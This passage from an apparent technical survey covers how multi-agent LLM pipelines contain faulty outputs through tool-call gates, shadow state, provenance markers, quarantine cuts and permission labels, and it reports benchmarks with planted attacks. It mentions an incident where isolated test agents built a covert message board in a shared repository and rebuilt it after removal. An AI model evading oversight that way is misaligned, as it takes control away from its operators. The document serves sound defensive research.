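| Only if the tool is safe | 0 | 214 |

The zero follows from the rule, since a gate that never runs unsafe tools early can't make this kind of mistake. The simulation measures how many correct calls the rule delays, which was about 41. The middle rule failed because, on replayed benchmark data, some wrong drafts had similarity scores as high as 0.9995, so no practical threshold separated them from correct ones. For the same reason, a high confidence score shouldn't be enough to release P2.

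*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to voice assistants, which start work while the user is still speaking. Read-only tools can run at once, while tools that change something wait for a "commit point", which comes when the user has finished and the model either moves on to a new call or pauses. This approach made assistants 1.3 to 1.7 times faster with large cloud models and 1.6 to 2.2 times faster with small ones. The commit point depends partly on the model's behaviour. In a pipeline with markers, the gate would also have to check that the call carries no markers.

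SpecAgent uses this division to reduce the work its larger model does. The small model carries out reads as it drafts but stops at the first action that would change something, and the larger model then reviews the draft. On two sets of customer-service tasks, SpecAgent succeeded in 86.0% and 87.7% of attempts, compared with 86.0% and 88.6% when the larger model did everything, and it took about half the time. On longer business workflows, it closed only 44% of the quality gap between the two models, so reviewing actions just before they happen doesn't fully make up for weak work earlier on.

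#### What tools declare about themselves

All these gates depend on someone classifying the tools correctly. Hooper and colleagues classified them by hand, which is feasible for a few dozen tools. Larger systems often connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface in which a tool's description can indicate whether the tool only reads data and whether its changes are destructive.

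*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected these declarations for 98,291 tools and found that 26.0% had none, and only 12.9% had a usable declaration of whether their changes are destructive. The declarations are also voluntary, and the protocol doesn't enforce them. The safest default is to treat an unlabelled tool as irreversible. This default is less restrictive in a marking scheme than in speculative tool calling, because the gate applies it only to actions that carry a marker.

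The declarations also don't specify how to check whether an action took effect. Suppose a reviewer clears E2, the gate sends P2, and the connection fails before the bank replies. Sending the payment again may pay the supplier twice, and assuming it went through may leave the supplier unpaid. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the pipeline can't resolve this alone. The bank has to offer a way to look up the payment or recognise a repeat.

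*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept an identifier for the whole task, declare whether each operation is reversible, and treat changes as tentative until the caller confirms them. If the bank worked this way, the company could submit P2 immediately and confirm it once E2 is clear.

### Cordon: a copy and an outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule of early use and late release to a whole task. In its main example, an agent investigates a service outage. The agent reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log, writes a note for the repair team and prepares a Slack message. Each step is reasonable, but the key may reach the Slack channel through the summary. A check on the message alone could miss the key if the summary has reworded or encoded it.

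Cordon intercepts each tool call just before it runs and handles the task in four stages:

1. File changes go into "shadow state", a private copy that the agent's later steps can read.
2. Messages and other external actions go into an outbox, along with a record of the results they depend on.
3. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the changes, the waiting actions and the dependencies together against its rules.
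4. If the checks pass, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and sends the messages. If they fail, it discards the copy and cancels whatever is still in the outbox.

The rules cover matters such as secrets, untrusted input and permissions. To use Cordon for the invoices, the company would have to add a rule against payments that depend on a rejected output. The outbox already stores the dependencies that the rule would need.

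#### The 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files.

| | Stopped before the action | Detected afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The agent was a commercial product running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the researchers constructed the workflows, basing them on tasks from existing benchmarks. They also wrote adapters to stand in for the existing defences, rather than running them as sold. Each adapter imitates the point at which one type of defence acts and the information it has there. The 45 workflows combine nine types of defence with five types of risk, so the 14 is a total across nine adapters that each faced five workflows.

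The risks also match the rules that Cordon enforces, so the result doesn't show how Cordon would handle risks its designers had not considered. It is still good evidence that checking the whole flow catches problems that separate checks miss. Because every workflow was harmful, the result provides little evidence about false alarms. On samples from two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it, scoring 90.0% against 87.5% on one and 100% both times on the other.

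Including time spent on approvals, the average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon, 31.4 seconds with Cordon when the approval policy accepted every request, and 23.6 seconds with Cordon when the policy rejected risky requests. The last figure is lower partly because rejection ended tasks early, leaving some of the agent's work undone.

In 15 trials of failed tasks, Cordon discarded the file changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume every time. With Git, the agent could resume in 12 of the trials when Git also deleted untracked files, and in none when it didn't.

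### Holding only the dependents

Cordon can hold one action while a person reviews it, but if Cordon's final check fails, it aborts the entire task. If the invoice job ran as one Cordon task and failed that check, it would lose P1 and P3, just as if the pipeline had halted.

Other systems also discard more than they need to. When SpecAgent's larger model rejects a step, the system discards every later step in the draft, because each one may depend on the mistake. *AOSpec* (2026), which runs likely next actions in separate copies of the environment, discards all the remaining copies whenever it commits one, so it doesn't have to analyse dependencies. This is sensible when the discarded work takes seconds to repeat, but it would be a poor way to handle a supplier's payment.

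Releasing part of a task carries its own risk. Trofimov and Novikov describe a plan in which one branch reserves a meeting room and another sends invitations that name the room. If the system cancels the first branch and keeps the second, guests are invited to a room that nobody has booked. To prevent this, the system must track dependencies between actions and control when each action goes out. Trofimov and Novikov classify Cordon as a system that works on whole tasks, and Atomix as one that also tracks these dependencies.

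For the invoice job, holding only P2 and M has four requirements:

- **A separate unit for each action.** Atomix groups only those effects that have to succeed or fail together, so each payment can be its own transaction. If the company sends the bank one file with all three payments, the file is a single action and E2's marker holds all of it.
- **A complete list of inputs.** Before releasing a transaction, Atomix "seals" it, and any later attempt to add an input aborts it. Without this step, the gate could release P3 just before the payment step reads a total that includes E2.
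- **Local changes that come apart.** If the agent enters all three payments in one copy of the accounts, the pipeline has to be able to remove the entry for P2 and keep the others. A running balance makes this harder, because every later line includes the 8,400.
- **A list of actions that belong together.** Suppose a supplier group gives a discount only if the company pays all three invoices on the same day. P1 carries no marker, but paying it alone would lose the discount, so it may have to wait for P2.

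The provenance graph helps with the first three requirements but can't supply the fourth, because it only records which step read what. Someone has to write down business rules such as the discount.

Hooper and colleagues' assistant already cancels tool calls selectively. It keeps a graph of its calls, and when it cancels one, it also cancels those that depend on that call's output. But it can discard a result cleanly only before the result enters the model's context.

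### Gates that don't stop the action

A pipeline can have an approval step and still carry out the actions that people reject. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, looked for this fault in public workflows for n8n, a tool for building automations by connecting ready-made steps. They chose 100 workflows that require human approval and ran the part after the decision twice with the same data, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject". They intercepted the calls to outside services, so no real message or post went out.

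| Stage | Workflows left |
|---|---|
| Selected | 100 |
| Both runs reached an end | 67 |
| "Approve" led to the action | 65 |
| The two runs were comparable | 59 |
| "Reject" stopped the action | 55 |
| "Reject" did not stop the action | 4 |

Three of the four faulty workflows waited for the person's reply but never checked it. Whatever the reply was, one sent a message to a customer, one ordered a video and one published a social media post. The fourth followed a separate path after a rejection, but that path recorded the item's status as "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it.

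All four workflows passed an inspection that checked only whether they had an approval step. To find the fault, someone had to press "Reject" and watch what happened. The cause was ordinary program logic, not a model ignoring its instructions. In a separate test with three language models, none carried out a rejected action in 300 attempts. The 6.8% failure rate isn't an estimate for n8n workflows in general, because the researchers selected workflows whose approval paths they could interpret.

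An adapter like the one in *Guarded Commits* should prevent the first kind of fault, because it would check the recorded decision itself instead of relying on the workflow to take the right path. The invoice gate should likewise look up E2's marker when P2 arrives, even if an earlier step was supposed to have filtered out marked payments.

Deng and colleagues also found gates that lost approved actions. In Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, they approved two cancellations in a single reply, but only one went through in each of the three tasks they tried. CrewAI, another framework, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had stored the approvals, but its scheduler no longer listed the actions as pending. To a supplier, a payment lost this way looks the same as one the gate is still holding.

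A third framework, Agno, released actions whose conditions had changed during the wait. In one test, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used up part of that reserve. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four cases where the person had approved it, because it didn't check the condition again. P2 could wait for days while someone contacts the supplier, so when the accounts payable manager approves it, the gate should check the amount, bank details and remaining markers again before sending the money.

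## Containing an output that other steps have already used

The gate can hold P2 only if the marker on E2 has reached it by the time P2 arrives. A late verdict is a flag that comes after other steps have read the output. The pipeline then has to find those steps and stop their actions while they are still running. Suppose the extraction step produces E2 at 10:30, but because the order system is slow, the purchase-order check doesn't reject E2 until 10:42.

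| State at 10:42 | Example | What the pipeline can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The action has taken effect | the bank has paid P2 | nothing at the gate; someone has to ask for the money back |
| The action is waiting | M is in the outbox | hold it |
| A step has used E2 but hasn't requested an action | the forecasting step is working from M | pause the step, or block what it sends later |
| A step hasn't read E2 yet | next week's cash plan | hide E2, or pass on the marker |

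Most of the harm that the pipeline can still prevent comes from steps that haven't requested their actions yet. Zhan and colleagues, who built the Airlock system, measured this in seven workflows. By the time a late alert came, a median of five tasks had used the bad output, about half the number it would eventually have reached. Agents had requested only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable, so emptying the queue of waiting actions would have prevented almost none of them.

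A pipeline can avoid some late verdicts by waiting for its checks to finish. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running the check alongside the agent when speed matters more. But waiting doesn't help when the check misses an error that only shows up downstream. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. Something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Agents responded in 34, sometimes without a clear flag, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief. A language model labeled these runs, and the researchers have not yet checked its labels against human ones, so the exact shares are uncertain.

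### Why cancelling the source isn't enough

Cancelling the agent that produced a bad output may not stop its work. In A2A, cancellation is only an attempt, and under the Model Context Protocol the receiver may ignore a cancellation request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that this cooperative design does not guarantee the reversal of remote work that has already advanced. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested cancellation in widely used agent frameworks and found that a tool running in its own thread could still complete its action after the run appeared to the caller to have stopped.

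Even if cancellation works perfectly, it stops only the agent that produced the output. If the extraction agent stops at 10:42, the reporting agent still has the figure 8,400 in its context and will use it in whatever it writes next.

### Keeping suspicious changes in a separate version

Database researchers faced the same problem with fraudulent transactions. Liu points out in *Architectures for Intrusion Tolerant Database Systems* that a server could run over 1,000 transactions a second, so a detector that takes two seconds lets more than 2,000 run before it raises an alarm. Any of them may have read the damaged data. A faster detector would usually miss more attacks or raise more false alarms.

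Liu, Jajodia and McCollum (2000), in *Intrusion confinement by isolation in information systems*, propose isolating suspicious actions before the verdict is certain. Liu, in *DAIS*, describes how this works on an Oracle database:

1. Each item starts with one main version.
2. When a suspicious user first changes an item, the system copies it and applies the change to the copy.
3. That user's later reads return the copy if there is one, and the main version otherwise.
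4. Everyone else reads and changes only main versions.
5. If the user turns out to be malicious, the system discards the copies. If the user is innocent, it merges them into the main database.

The suspicious user keeps working and still sees other people's updates, but nobody else depends on the suspicious changes. The invoice pipeline could record a payment based on an unchecked E2 in a separate version of the accounts, while the steps for P1 and P3 use the main version.

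Merging is the difficult part. Suppose a suspicious user reads this month's budget and then changes supplier 2's credit limit. Meanwhile, a trusted user reads the old credit limit and changes the budget. Each relied on a value that the other replaced, so running the transactions one after the other, in either order, couldn't have produced this result. To find such conflicts, the system draws an arrow from each transaction to any that must come after it. If the arrows form a loop, the system must undo at least one transaction in the loop, along with anything that depended on that transaction.

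Liu puts the overhead of undoing this work at about 5%. That figure comes from a 1984 simulation of databases that had temporarily lost contact with each other, so it is weak evidence about agents, which may share far more data. Isolation also requires early suspicion, so it would help if the pipeline treated E2 as suspect from 10:30, but not if E2 looked fine until 10:42.

### Holding too much, then releasing what proves clean

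Damage that has already spread can spread further through new transactions while the system traces the affected records and blocks each one it finds. If the damage spreads faster than the system can repair it, the repair may never finish.

Liu and Jajodia, in *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance*, reverse the order:

1. Block everything the bad transaction wrote, and everything anyone has updated since it finished.
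2. Abort any running transaction that has already read blocked data.
3. Go through the log from the bad transaction onwards. Release records that prove clean, and repair the others before releasing them.

The initial block needs no tracing, because every record has a time stamp and a record that hasn't changed since the bad transaction can't be damaged. In the invoice pipeline, the block would cover everything written since 10:30, possibly including P1 and P3. The pipeline would release those two after confirming that they don't depend on E2.

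Releasing a record after finding one clean update is unsafe because another update may be suspect. Suppose the pipeline keeps a running total of the month's payments. At 10:33 a step adds 2,000 from E3, and at 10:36 another adds a suspect 8,400 from E2. If the system checks the 10:33 update, finds nothing wrong and releases the total, later steps will read the current value, which includes the 8,400.

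Liu and Jajodia's remedy is to release a record only if its time stamp is no later than that of the update under review. The total is stamped 10:36, so it stays blocked until the system reaches and repairs the 10:36 update. They prove that under this rule no damage spreads after the initial block. If the record's stamp matches that of a clean update, that update produced the current value, and the block prevents anyone from changing the record in the meantime.

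This method also withholds good data until the system clears it. To speed up the release, Liu and Jajodia work out in advance which types of transaction can affect each other. In a standard benchmark modeling a wholesale supplier, recording a delivery can't affect the entry of new orders, so the system can release new orders without reading the log in detail. This is safe only if the description of each type lists everything that type might read or write. A company could write such descriptions for a pipeline with fixed steps, but this would be very hard for an agent that chooses what to read.

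### Airlock's tree and graph

Airlock applies these ideas to agents running on several machines. It keeps permissions and data flow in separate structures, because an agent often reads data from agents that have no authority over it.

Permissions follow a delegation tree. When a parent agent *p* gives a task to a child *c*, the child's permissions satisfy

Scope(*c*) ⊆ Grant(agent(*c*)) ∩ Scope(*p*)

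The child can take an action only if the administrator allows it to and the parent may take that action itself. The agents hold no device credentials. A program on each machine checks their messages and actions, records them in a journal and applies containment commands. It can reversibly pause a task, hold whatever a task sends, or hold a single message or action. It can also permanently withdraw a task's permission, block its access to a particular device, or revoke a credential.

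A central coordinator combines the journals into a provenance graph, in which markers follow a timed rule. A step *v* carries a marker if it is an origin, or if it used a marked item *u* and

t_mark(*u*) ≤ t_use(*u* → *v*)

Here t_mark is the time the fault reached *u*, even if the alert came much later. If someone introduces an error into the supplier register at 10:20 and the check finds it at 10:42, a payment step that read the register at 10:25 is marked, but one that read it at 10:15 is not. Markers also pass from one turn of a shared conversation to the next. Unless a task declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything delivered to it as used, as the whole-context rule does.

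#### Full quarantine

By default, Airlock pauses every marked task, withdraws its permission to send anything, and holds its outputs and pending actions. This requires only the trace, but it also stops any useful work that a marked agent does for other people. In the smart home, for example, the assistant stops answering questions altogether.

#### The minimum-cost cut

The alternative is to leave marked agents running and block only the routes to protected actions, which are external actions the operator has decided marked data must never cause. The smart home's operator protects device commands but not replies to users, so after the late alert, Airlock withdraws the assistant's permission to operate the lamp but still lets it reply.

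To choose what to block, the coordinator draws a graph of the work now in progress and the actions it could lead to. Each available switch, such as pausing a task, has a cost that estimates how much healthy work it would stop. Airlock looks for the cheapest set of switches that leaves no path from marked work to a protected action. A switch counts as blocking an action only if it can work in time:

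t_now + β + L < d

β allows 50 milliseconds for planning, L is the estimated time for the command to take effect on the relevant machine (400 milliseconds by default), and *d* is the earliest moment the action could take effect. If P2 could reach the bank in 300 milliseconds, Airlock can't rely on a switch that takes up to 450. The company could give itself more time by scheduling each payment for the end of the day.

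Deadlines can justify using two switches that appear to overlap. In one of Zhan and colleagues' examples, a switch with a cost of 1 covers three actions but takes effect in time to stop only two. Another, with a cost of 10, takes effect in time to stop the third. Blocking any single action directly has a cost of 100, so the best choice is to use both switches, for a total cost of 11.

Finding the least disruptive set of switches is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. It is easy when the switches on each task are nested, so that pausing a task blocks everything that withdrawing its permission would block. Zhan and colleagues prove that a standard network-flow calculation then gives the exact answer, and it took about 0.03 milliseconds in their tests. The nesting can fail when several tasks share a credential, and in those cases Airlock uses slower exact methods.

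### Fencing first and releasing later

The coordinator's view is always slightly out of date because the journals reach it at different times. An agent may have passed the bad figure to a colleague a moment ago on another machine. The minimum-cost version of Airlock therefore works in a fixed order:

1. **Fence.** Apply the cheapest cut, and label every task that marked data could still reach so that its machine holds anything new it tries to send. If a deadline is too close or a check fails, also hold everything that could leave the marked tasks.
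2. **Converge.** Wait until each machine confirms its switches and reports its position in its journal. Read every journal up to that position, update the markers, and check that no path to a protected action remains open. Zhan and colleagues call the moment when all of this holds τ₁.
3. **Prune.** Recalculate the cheapest cut and release the surplus holds, but only where the remaining ones still block every path.

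Like Liu and Jajodia's method, this approach holds more than necessary at first and releases something only when the system has evidence that doing so is safe. Airlock can start with a smaller hold because it already has a provenance graph when the alert arrives. The labels in the fencing step matter because agents keep producing messages while the coordinator waits. Zhan and colleagues tested a model of the protocol in which they labelled only the marked tasks, not the other tasks that marked data could reach. Harmful actions got through after τ₁ in 31 of 400 runs.

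### The safety theorem

The theorem is that from τ₁ onwards, no marked action takes effect at any protected destination that the convergence check covered. The proof has a case for each event that could follow. A held action can't take effect, a new message from a labelled task goes straight on hold, and Airlock releases a hold only if the remaining holds still block every path. So if no path was open at τ₁, none of these events can open one.

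The guarantee doesn't cover actions that take effect between the alert and τ₁. In the main tests this interval had a median of 0.18 seconds and was under 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs, but it can be much longer. If one machine loses contact, τ₁ may never arrive. Airlock then keeps its holds in place, which also stops good work, and doesn't report the fault as contained. The theorem also doesn't cover bad data already in an agent's memory, which needs repair methods like those in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026).

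The guarantee also depends on the alert identifying the true origin. Suppose the check detects only that the total in M looks wrong. If Airlock traces forward from M, it finds the budget forecast but misses P2, which comes from E2 by another route. In 36 runs, Zhan and colleagues gave Airlock and two simpler versions of it only a downstream symptom, and had them start from the most likely candidate. All three ranked the symptom first and the true origin second every time. Starting from the symptom worked in 27 runs and failed in the other nine, where a corrupted plan had reached every agent. Treating both candidates as origins would probably have caught more but also over-marked more.

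Another assumption is complete mediation, meaning that every read, message and external action passes through the enforcing system. If an employee copies the figure 8,400 from a draft into a separate payment form, Airlock has no record of it and cannot stop it.

Finally, the theorem assumes that agents may malfunction or act on bad data but don't try to evade Airlock. This may be hard to guarantee. Zhan and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's test agents, meant to be isolated from one another, used a shared software repository as a message board. After OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, newly started agents built another board within two days. The incident shows why stopping the source is inadequate, but also that agents can find channels nobody intended to provide.

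### Results in the smart home

In the smart-home service, the best response depended on when the alert came. The early alert came before the assistant had read the corrupted schedule. The late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, when seven wrong lamp commands had already gone through. The figures below are averages over five runs and count only what happened after the alert.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands, early alert | Wrong lamp commands, late alert | Correct answers, early alert | Wrong answers, late alert | Good automation commands, late alert |
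|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 13 | 0 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the bad schedule | 0 | 13 | 45 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links | 17 | 11 | 0 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum-cost cut | 0 | 0 | 9 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule was the best response to the early alert, because the assistant then never read it and answered all 45 questions correctly. Airlock protected the lamp too, but each version blocked the schedule in time in only one run out of five, so the average was nine correct answers. These failures seem to result partly from how the cut values replies. In a simulation that gave wrong replies no value, the cut blocked the schedule in all 120 runs.

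After the late alert, both versions of Airlock protected the lamp without stopping the automation agent. But the minimum-cost cut kept the assistant running, and the assistant gave almost as many wrong answers as it would have without any containment. If staff might pay a supplier based on a chatbot's answer, the company should treat that answer as a protected action.

Zhan and colleagues also ran language-model agents that prepared real meeting rooms from a shared calendar, with lamps and announcements as the protected actions. They corrupted one booking, and in every faulted run the model that read it accepted the error. Without containment, 60 wrong actions went through after the alert with one model, Qwen 3.8 27B. Airlock reduced this to zero for every model tested, across 161 scored runs. When the error entered through the main planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered,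 while the minimum-cost cut let the assistant answer five correctly. Unlike in the smart-home service, most of the questions didn't concern the corrupted entry.

### Results on larger workflows

The broadest comparison used 54 runs of seven-agent workflows spread across three sites, each with a planted fault. Scripted workers replaced the language models so that every response was tested under the same conditions. A run counts as clean if no marked action takes effect at a protected destination between the alert and the end of the run.

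| Response | Clean runs (of 54) | Median kept work | Control messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the faulty output | 3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 12 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Stop everything downstream in the plan | 54 | 0.38 | 34 |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 0.65 | 7 |
| Hold marked outputs and actions, pause nobody | 54 | 0.94 | 7 |
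| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 0.83 | 12 |
| Airlock, minimum-cost cut | 54 | 1.0 | 26.5 |

Responses that targeted only the source kept nearly all the good work but usually let bad actions through. Stopping everything the plan placed downstream prevented those actions but lost most of the good work. The recorded reads are more selective than the plan because they show what each agent actually received and when.

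Over 48 matched runs, Airlock's minimum-cost cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than its other version, a difference that could be due to chance. The medians of 0.83 and 1.0 exaggerate this difference. A simpler method that picked switches one at a time, by cost, also had a median of 1.0. Exact optimisation adds little in workflows this small because they often have only one or two sensible places to cut.

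The cut was more useful when marked agents kept spreading the fault by starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions. In ten runs with the most intense spread, it kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%. This advantage didn't appear in a broader simulation. Across 1,860 pairs of runs with spread, the cut was clean 0.91 percentage points more often but kept 0.76 points less work.

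#### Compared with A2A and LangGraph

Zhan and colleagues also tested LangGraph's built-in controls on some of the workflows they had used to compare Airlock with A2A. LangGraph is a framework for building agents as graphs of steps.

| Control | Clean runs | Median kept work |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
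| LangGraph, block and resume | 6 of 18 | 68 points below Airlock's cut in paired runs |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum-cost cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The 16% figure understates the value of returning to a checkpoint when the work is easy to repeat, because LangGraph eventually completed a median of 100% of the healthy tasks. But it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions in the process. In the invoice pipeline, a repeated action could pay supplier 1 twice, unless the bank recognises the duplicate.

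### When holding actions at the gate is enough

The invoice pipeline's gate holds marked actions without pausing anyone or calculating a cut. Zhan and colleagues simulated a similar rule that holds only the protected actions of marked tasks. When marked tasks didn't spread the fault further, the rule matched the minimum-cost cut in 839 of 840 runs.

When bad data spread further, the simple rule fell behind by 5.3 percentage points in clean runs and 6.2 points in kept work, because marked agents could still pass bad data to others, whose actions then had to be withheld too. Withdrawing the marked tasks' permission to send as well reduced both gaps to less than 0.3 points.

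The gate is therefore probably enough for a pipeline whose steps only prepare payments and write reports, provided that the late verdict reaches the gate before the payment goes out. If an agent delegates work or writes to shared memory, the gate is not enough, and the pipeline should at least stop the agent from sending marked data to other agents while someone reviews the flag.

### When the record falls behind

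The coordinator can't trace a read that hasn't been reported to it. To find out when this becomes a problem, Zhan and colleagues ran a 63-agent workflow on two computers, divided into 16, 32 or 63 logical sites, each with its own journal.

| | 16 sites | 32 sites | 63 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Runs that reached τ₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean runs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked actions after the alert, all runs | 9 | 59 | 11 |
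| Median journal delay in each run (seconds) | 26.7–35.3 | 32.5–70.0 | 52.4–90.8 |

Only one of the 22 runs was clean, and it was at the smallest number of sites. A single database took in all the journals and fell up to a minute and a half behind, so agents acted on marked data before the coordinator received the records showing that they had read it. The calculations didn't cause the problem, since the coordinator typically made its first decision within half a second and the sites confirmed commands in about 40 milliseconds.

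Airlock never reported these faults as contained and released no holds early, which is consistent with the theorem, but the operators would have had little protection. Zhan and colleagues' simulator had predicted that every paired run at 32 sites would be clean. In the simulator, the coordinator sees each event immediately, so the results for other large workflows are probably unreliable for the same reason. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the journals among several coordinators. The version they tested starts to fall behind with more than about ten agents on three machines.

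## Clearing markers and repairing what they reached

If the flag on E2 was a false alarm, someone has to clear the marker so that P2 and M can go out. If the flag was right, the wrong figure keeps its marker, and the pipeline has to replace the figure and redo whatever used it.

### Why markers pile up

A pipeline that only adds markers gets less useful over time. Suppose an agent writes notes in batches, each note draws on 20 notes from the batch before, and checks flag 2% of the first batch. Under the union rule, a note in the second batch stays unmarked only if all 20 of its sources are unmarked, which has a probability of 0.98^20, or about 67%. About a third of the second batch is therefore marked, and more than 99.9% of the third. In a real memory, notes also draw on older notes, so markers spread more slowly, but nothing reverses the trend.

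Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that reading more can't undo a restriction. APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) gives each agent run, or trajectory, a label (R, t). R is the set of people who may receive what the agent produces, and t is a trust level. When the agent reads an item labelled (R′, t′), its own label becomes

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Within one trajectory, permissions can only narrow, because an intersection can't add a reader and a minimum can't raise the trust level. With five possible readers and two trust levels, they can narrow at most six times. In the invoice job, an agent that has read the rejected 8,400 stays at the lower trust level even if it then reads ten correct invoices. Something outside the normal flow of data has to lift the restriction.

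### Four ways to clear a marker

An endorsement is an authorised decision to remove a marker from a value. Four kinds of evidence can support it, and each establishes something different.

| Basis | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A second check | the value meets the second rule | anything that rule doesn't cover |
| A person's decision | someone with authority accepted the value | the person may have had poor evidence |
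| Recomputation from unmarked inputs | the new value doesn't depend on the marked one | the new value may contain its own error |
| Reduction to a narrow format | the value has a permitted shape | the permitted value may be false |

A second check should test the doubt that caused the marker. Suppose an invoice lists 700 euros plus 140 tax, but the extraction step shifts every decimal point and reports 7,000 plus 1,400, for a total of 8,400. The arithmetic check passes because the figures still add up, but this doesn't justify clearing a marker set by the purchase-order check. A copy of the amended order would justify clearing it.

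Like FIDES's restricted answers, narrow formats help against planted instructions but not against wrong figures. One APPA component accepts yes/no values, bounded numbers and fixed lists, and rejects free text. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that it restricts the form of an answer but doesn't ensure that the answer is true. The figure 8,400 is a valid amount whether or not it is correct, so this method can't clear E2.

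The model that produced a value shouldn't be the one to clear it. If the extraction model misread a faint decimal comma, it may misread it again when asked to confirm the amount. Its answer would also depend on E2, because the model has to read E2 to judge it, so under the union rule the clearance would carry the marker it was meant to remove. Repeated attempts make this worse. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, describes work on agents that accept their own updates whenever a score improves. Such agents end up storing false updates that scored well by chance.

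A different model can act as the reviewer if it has its own access to the invoice and the order. It may still make mistakes, but the company can limit the damage by deciding in advance what the model may approve.

### What a refused agent can do next

When APPA refuses a call, it returns a list of the routes that the company's policy leaves open, which fall into seven kinds. Many other gates return only an error, and the agent then retries the same call or gives up.

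| Route | What happens | Effect on later permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the restriction | the agent makes a call that will narrow its label | they narrow |
| Meet a prerequisite | the agent completes a required step, such as logging a clearance | the completed step can satisfy later rules too |
| Obtain a ruling | an outside authority approves this one call | none |
| Clean the value | registered code produces a version without, say, personal details | the cleaned version has its own label |
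| Resolve an unknown label | registered code labels data from an unlabelled tool, up to a fixed ceiling | they may narrow |
| Branch with a fixed format | a temporary child agent reads the data and returns only permitted values | none, if policy accepts the returned value at the parent's level |
| Branch with cleaning | the child reads the data and registered code cleans its answer | the same |

The child agent inherits its parent's restrictions. Without that rule, an agent that had read a confidential file could start an unrestricted child and send the contents through it. The parent can discard the child without changing its own label, but this doesn't undo anything the child did outside the pipeline.

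APPA finds the routes by searching a finite graph of the registered steps. If those steps offer a way to clear the refusal, the search finds it; otherwise it ends with an empty list. A payment blocked for failing a trust requirement can be cleared only by a ruling or by registered code that cleans or labels the value.

#### Approvals for one exact call

APPA binds a ruling to the exact call. In a single step, it puts the call in its final form, obtains the approval, records it and sends the call. If the accounts payable manager approves a payment of 8,400 euros to supplier 2's account, the agent can't use that approval for another amount, another account or a second payment. The authority may be a person, a set of rules or another model, and the agent can't extend its mandate by anything it writes.

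A ruling differs from an endorsement in that it leaves the label unchanged. If the manager approves P2 by a ruling, M stays on hold. A manager who has seen the amended order should endorse E2 itself, which frees P2, M and the forecast together. A ruling suits cases where the doubt remains but one action has to go ahead, for example because a late payment would stop a delivery.

#### Measured results

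Kravchenko and colleagues built a benchmark of 20 office workflows, some with planted attacks, and ran each workflow ten times with each of three models. APPA's agents completed 176 to 180 of 200 runs per model, and no attack succeeded. The researchers also removed two of the routes in turn from the agent running GPT-5.6 Luna to find out how much the routes contributed.

| Agent | Runs completed (of 200) | Successful attacks |
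|---|---|---|
| Open policy, nothing blocked | 181 | 66 |
| APPA with all routes | 176 | 0 |
| APPA without child agents | 113 | 0 |
| APPA without the tool for carrying out remedies | 70 | 0 |

The gate stopped the attacks in all three guarded versions, but without the remedies the agent lost more than half of its completed work. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the workflows to exercise these mechanisms, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other jobs. Two set-ups based on FIDES completed 36 to 46% of the runs and let attacks succeed in 26 to 35%. This comparison is weak evidence against FIDES, because the researchers wrote both set-ups and left out several rules that the workflows need.

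On AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, APPA again stopped every attack in 720 runs. It completed 64 to 77% of the tasks, 14 to 28 percentage points fewer than unprotected agents. Part of the loss came from correct short answers that lacked the exact phrase the scoring program required. In a separate test of approvals, APPA withheld all 30 unauthorised messages and completed 24 of 30 authorised ones, while the FIDES set-ups blocked all 60.

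### Markers in long-term memory

A marker is easy to lose when an agent saves what it has learned. Suppose the March run stores the note "supplier 2 bills about 8,000 euros" without its marker. In April, a check of who wrote the note finds nothing wrong, because the company's own agent wrote it.

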